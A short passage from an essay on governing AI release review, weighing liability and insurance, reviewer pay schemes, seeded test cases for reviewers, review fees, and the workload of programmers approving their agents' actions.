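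Liability works well for AI harms that are traceable and that a company can afford to compensate, such as a deleted customer database. Compulsory insurance could extend liability to smaller developers. Liability does little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the company and its insurer. If the law made reviewers personally liable for false approvals but not for false denials, it would strengthen the bias toward denial that Schmidt complained about.

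Reviewers' pay creates incentives too. Paying for each decision rewards haste, and paying for each approval is worse. A salary avoids both problems but gives reviewers no particular reason to be quick or accurate. An employer could slip cases with known answers into the queue, some harmless and some dangerous, and reward reviewers for getting both kinds right.

Free review helps small developers and volunteers, but taxpayers or the gatekeeper's other customers pay for it. It also invites careless submissions, which make everyone wait longer. A gatekeeper could review each release free the first time and charge for repeated resubmissions, then refund the fee if the original refusal was wrong.

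Programmers already review their agents' actions on top of their normal work, without extra pay. An employer that wants careful reviews could count reviewing as part of the job and set aside time for it, which would also show how much working time the approval prompts take.
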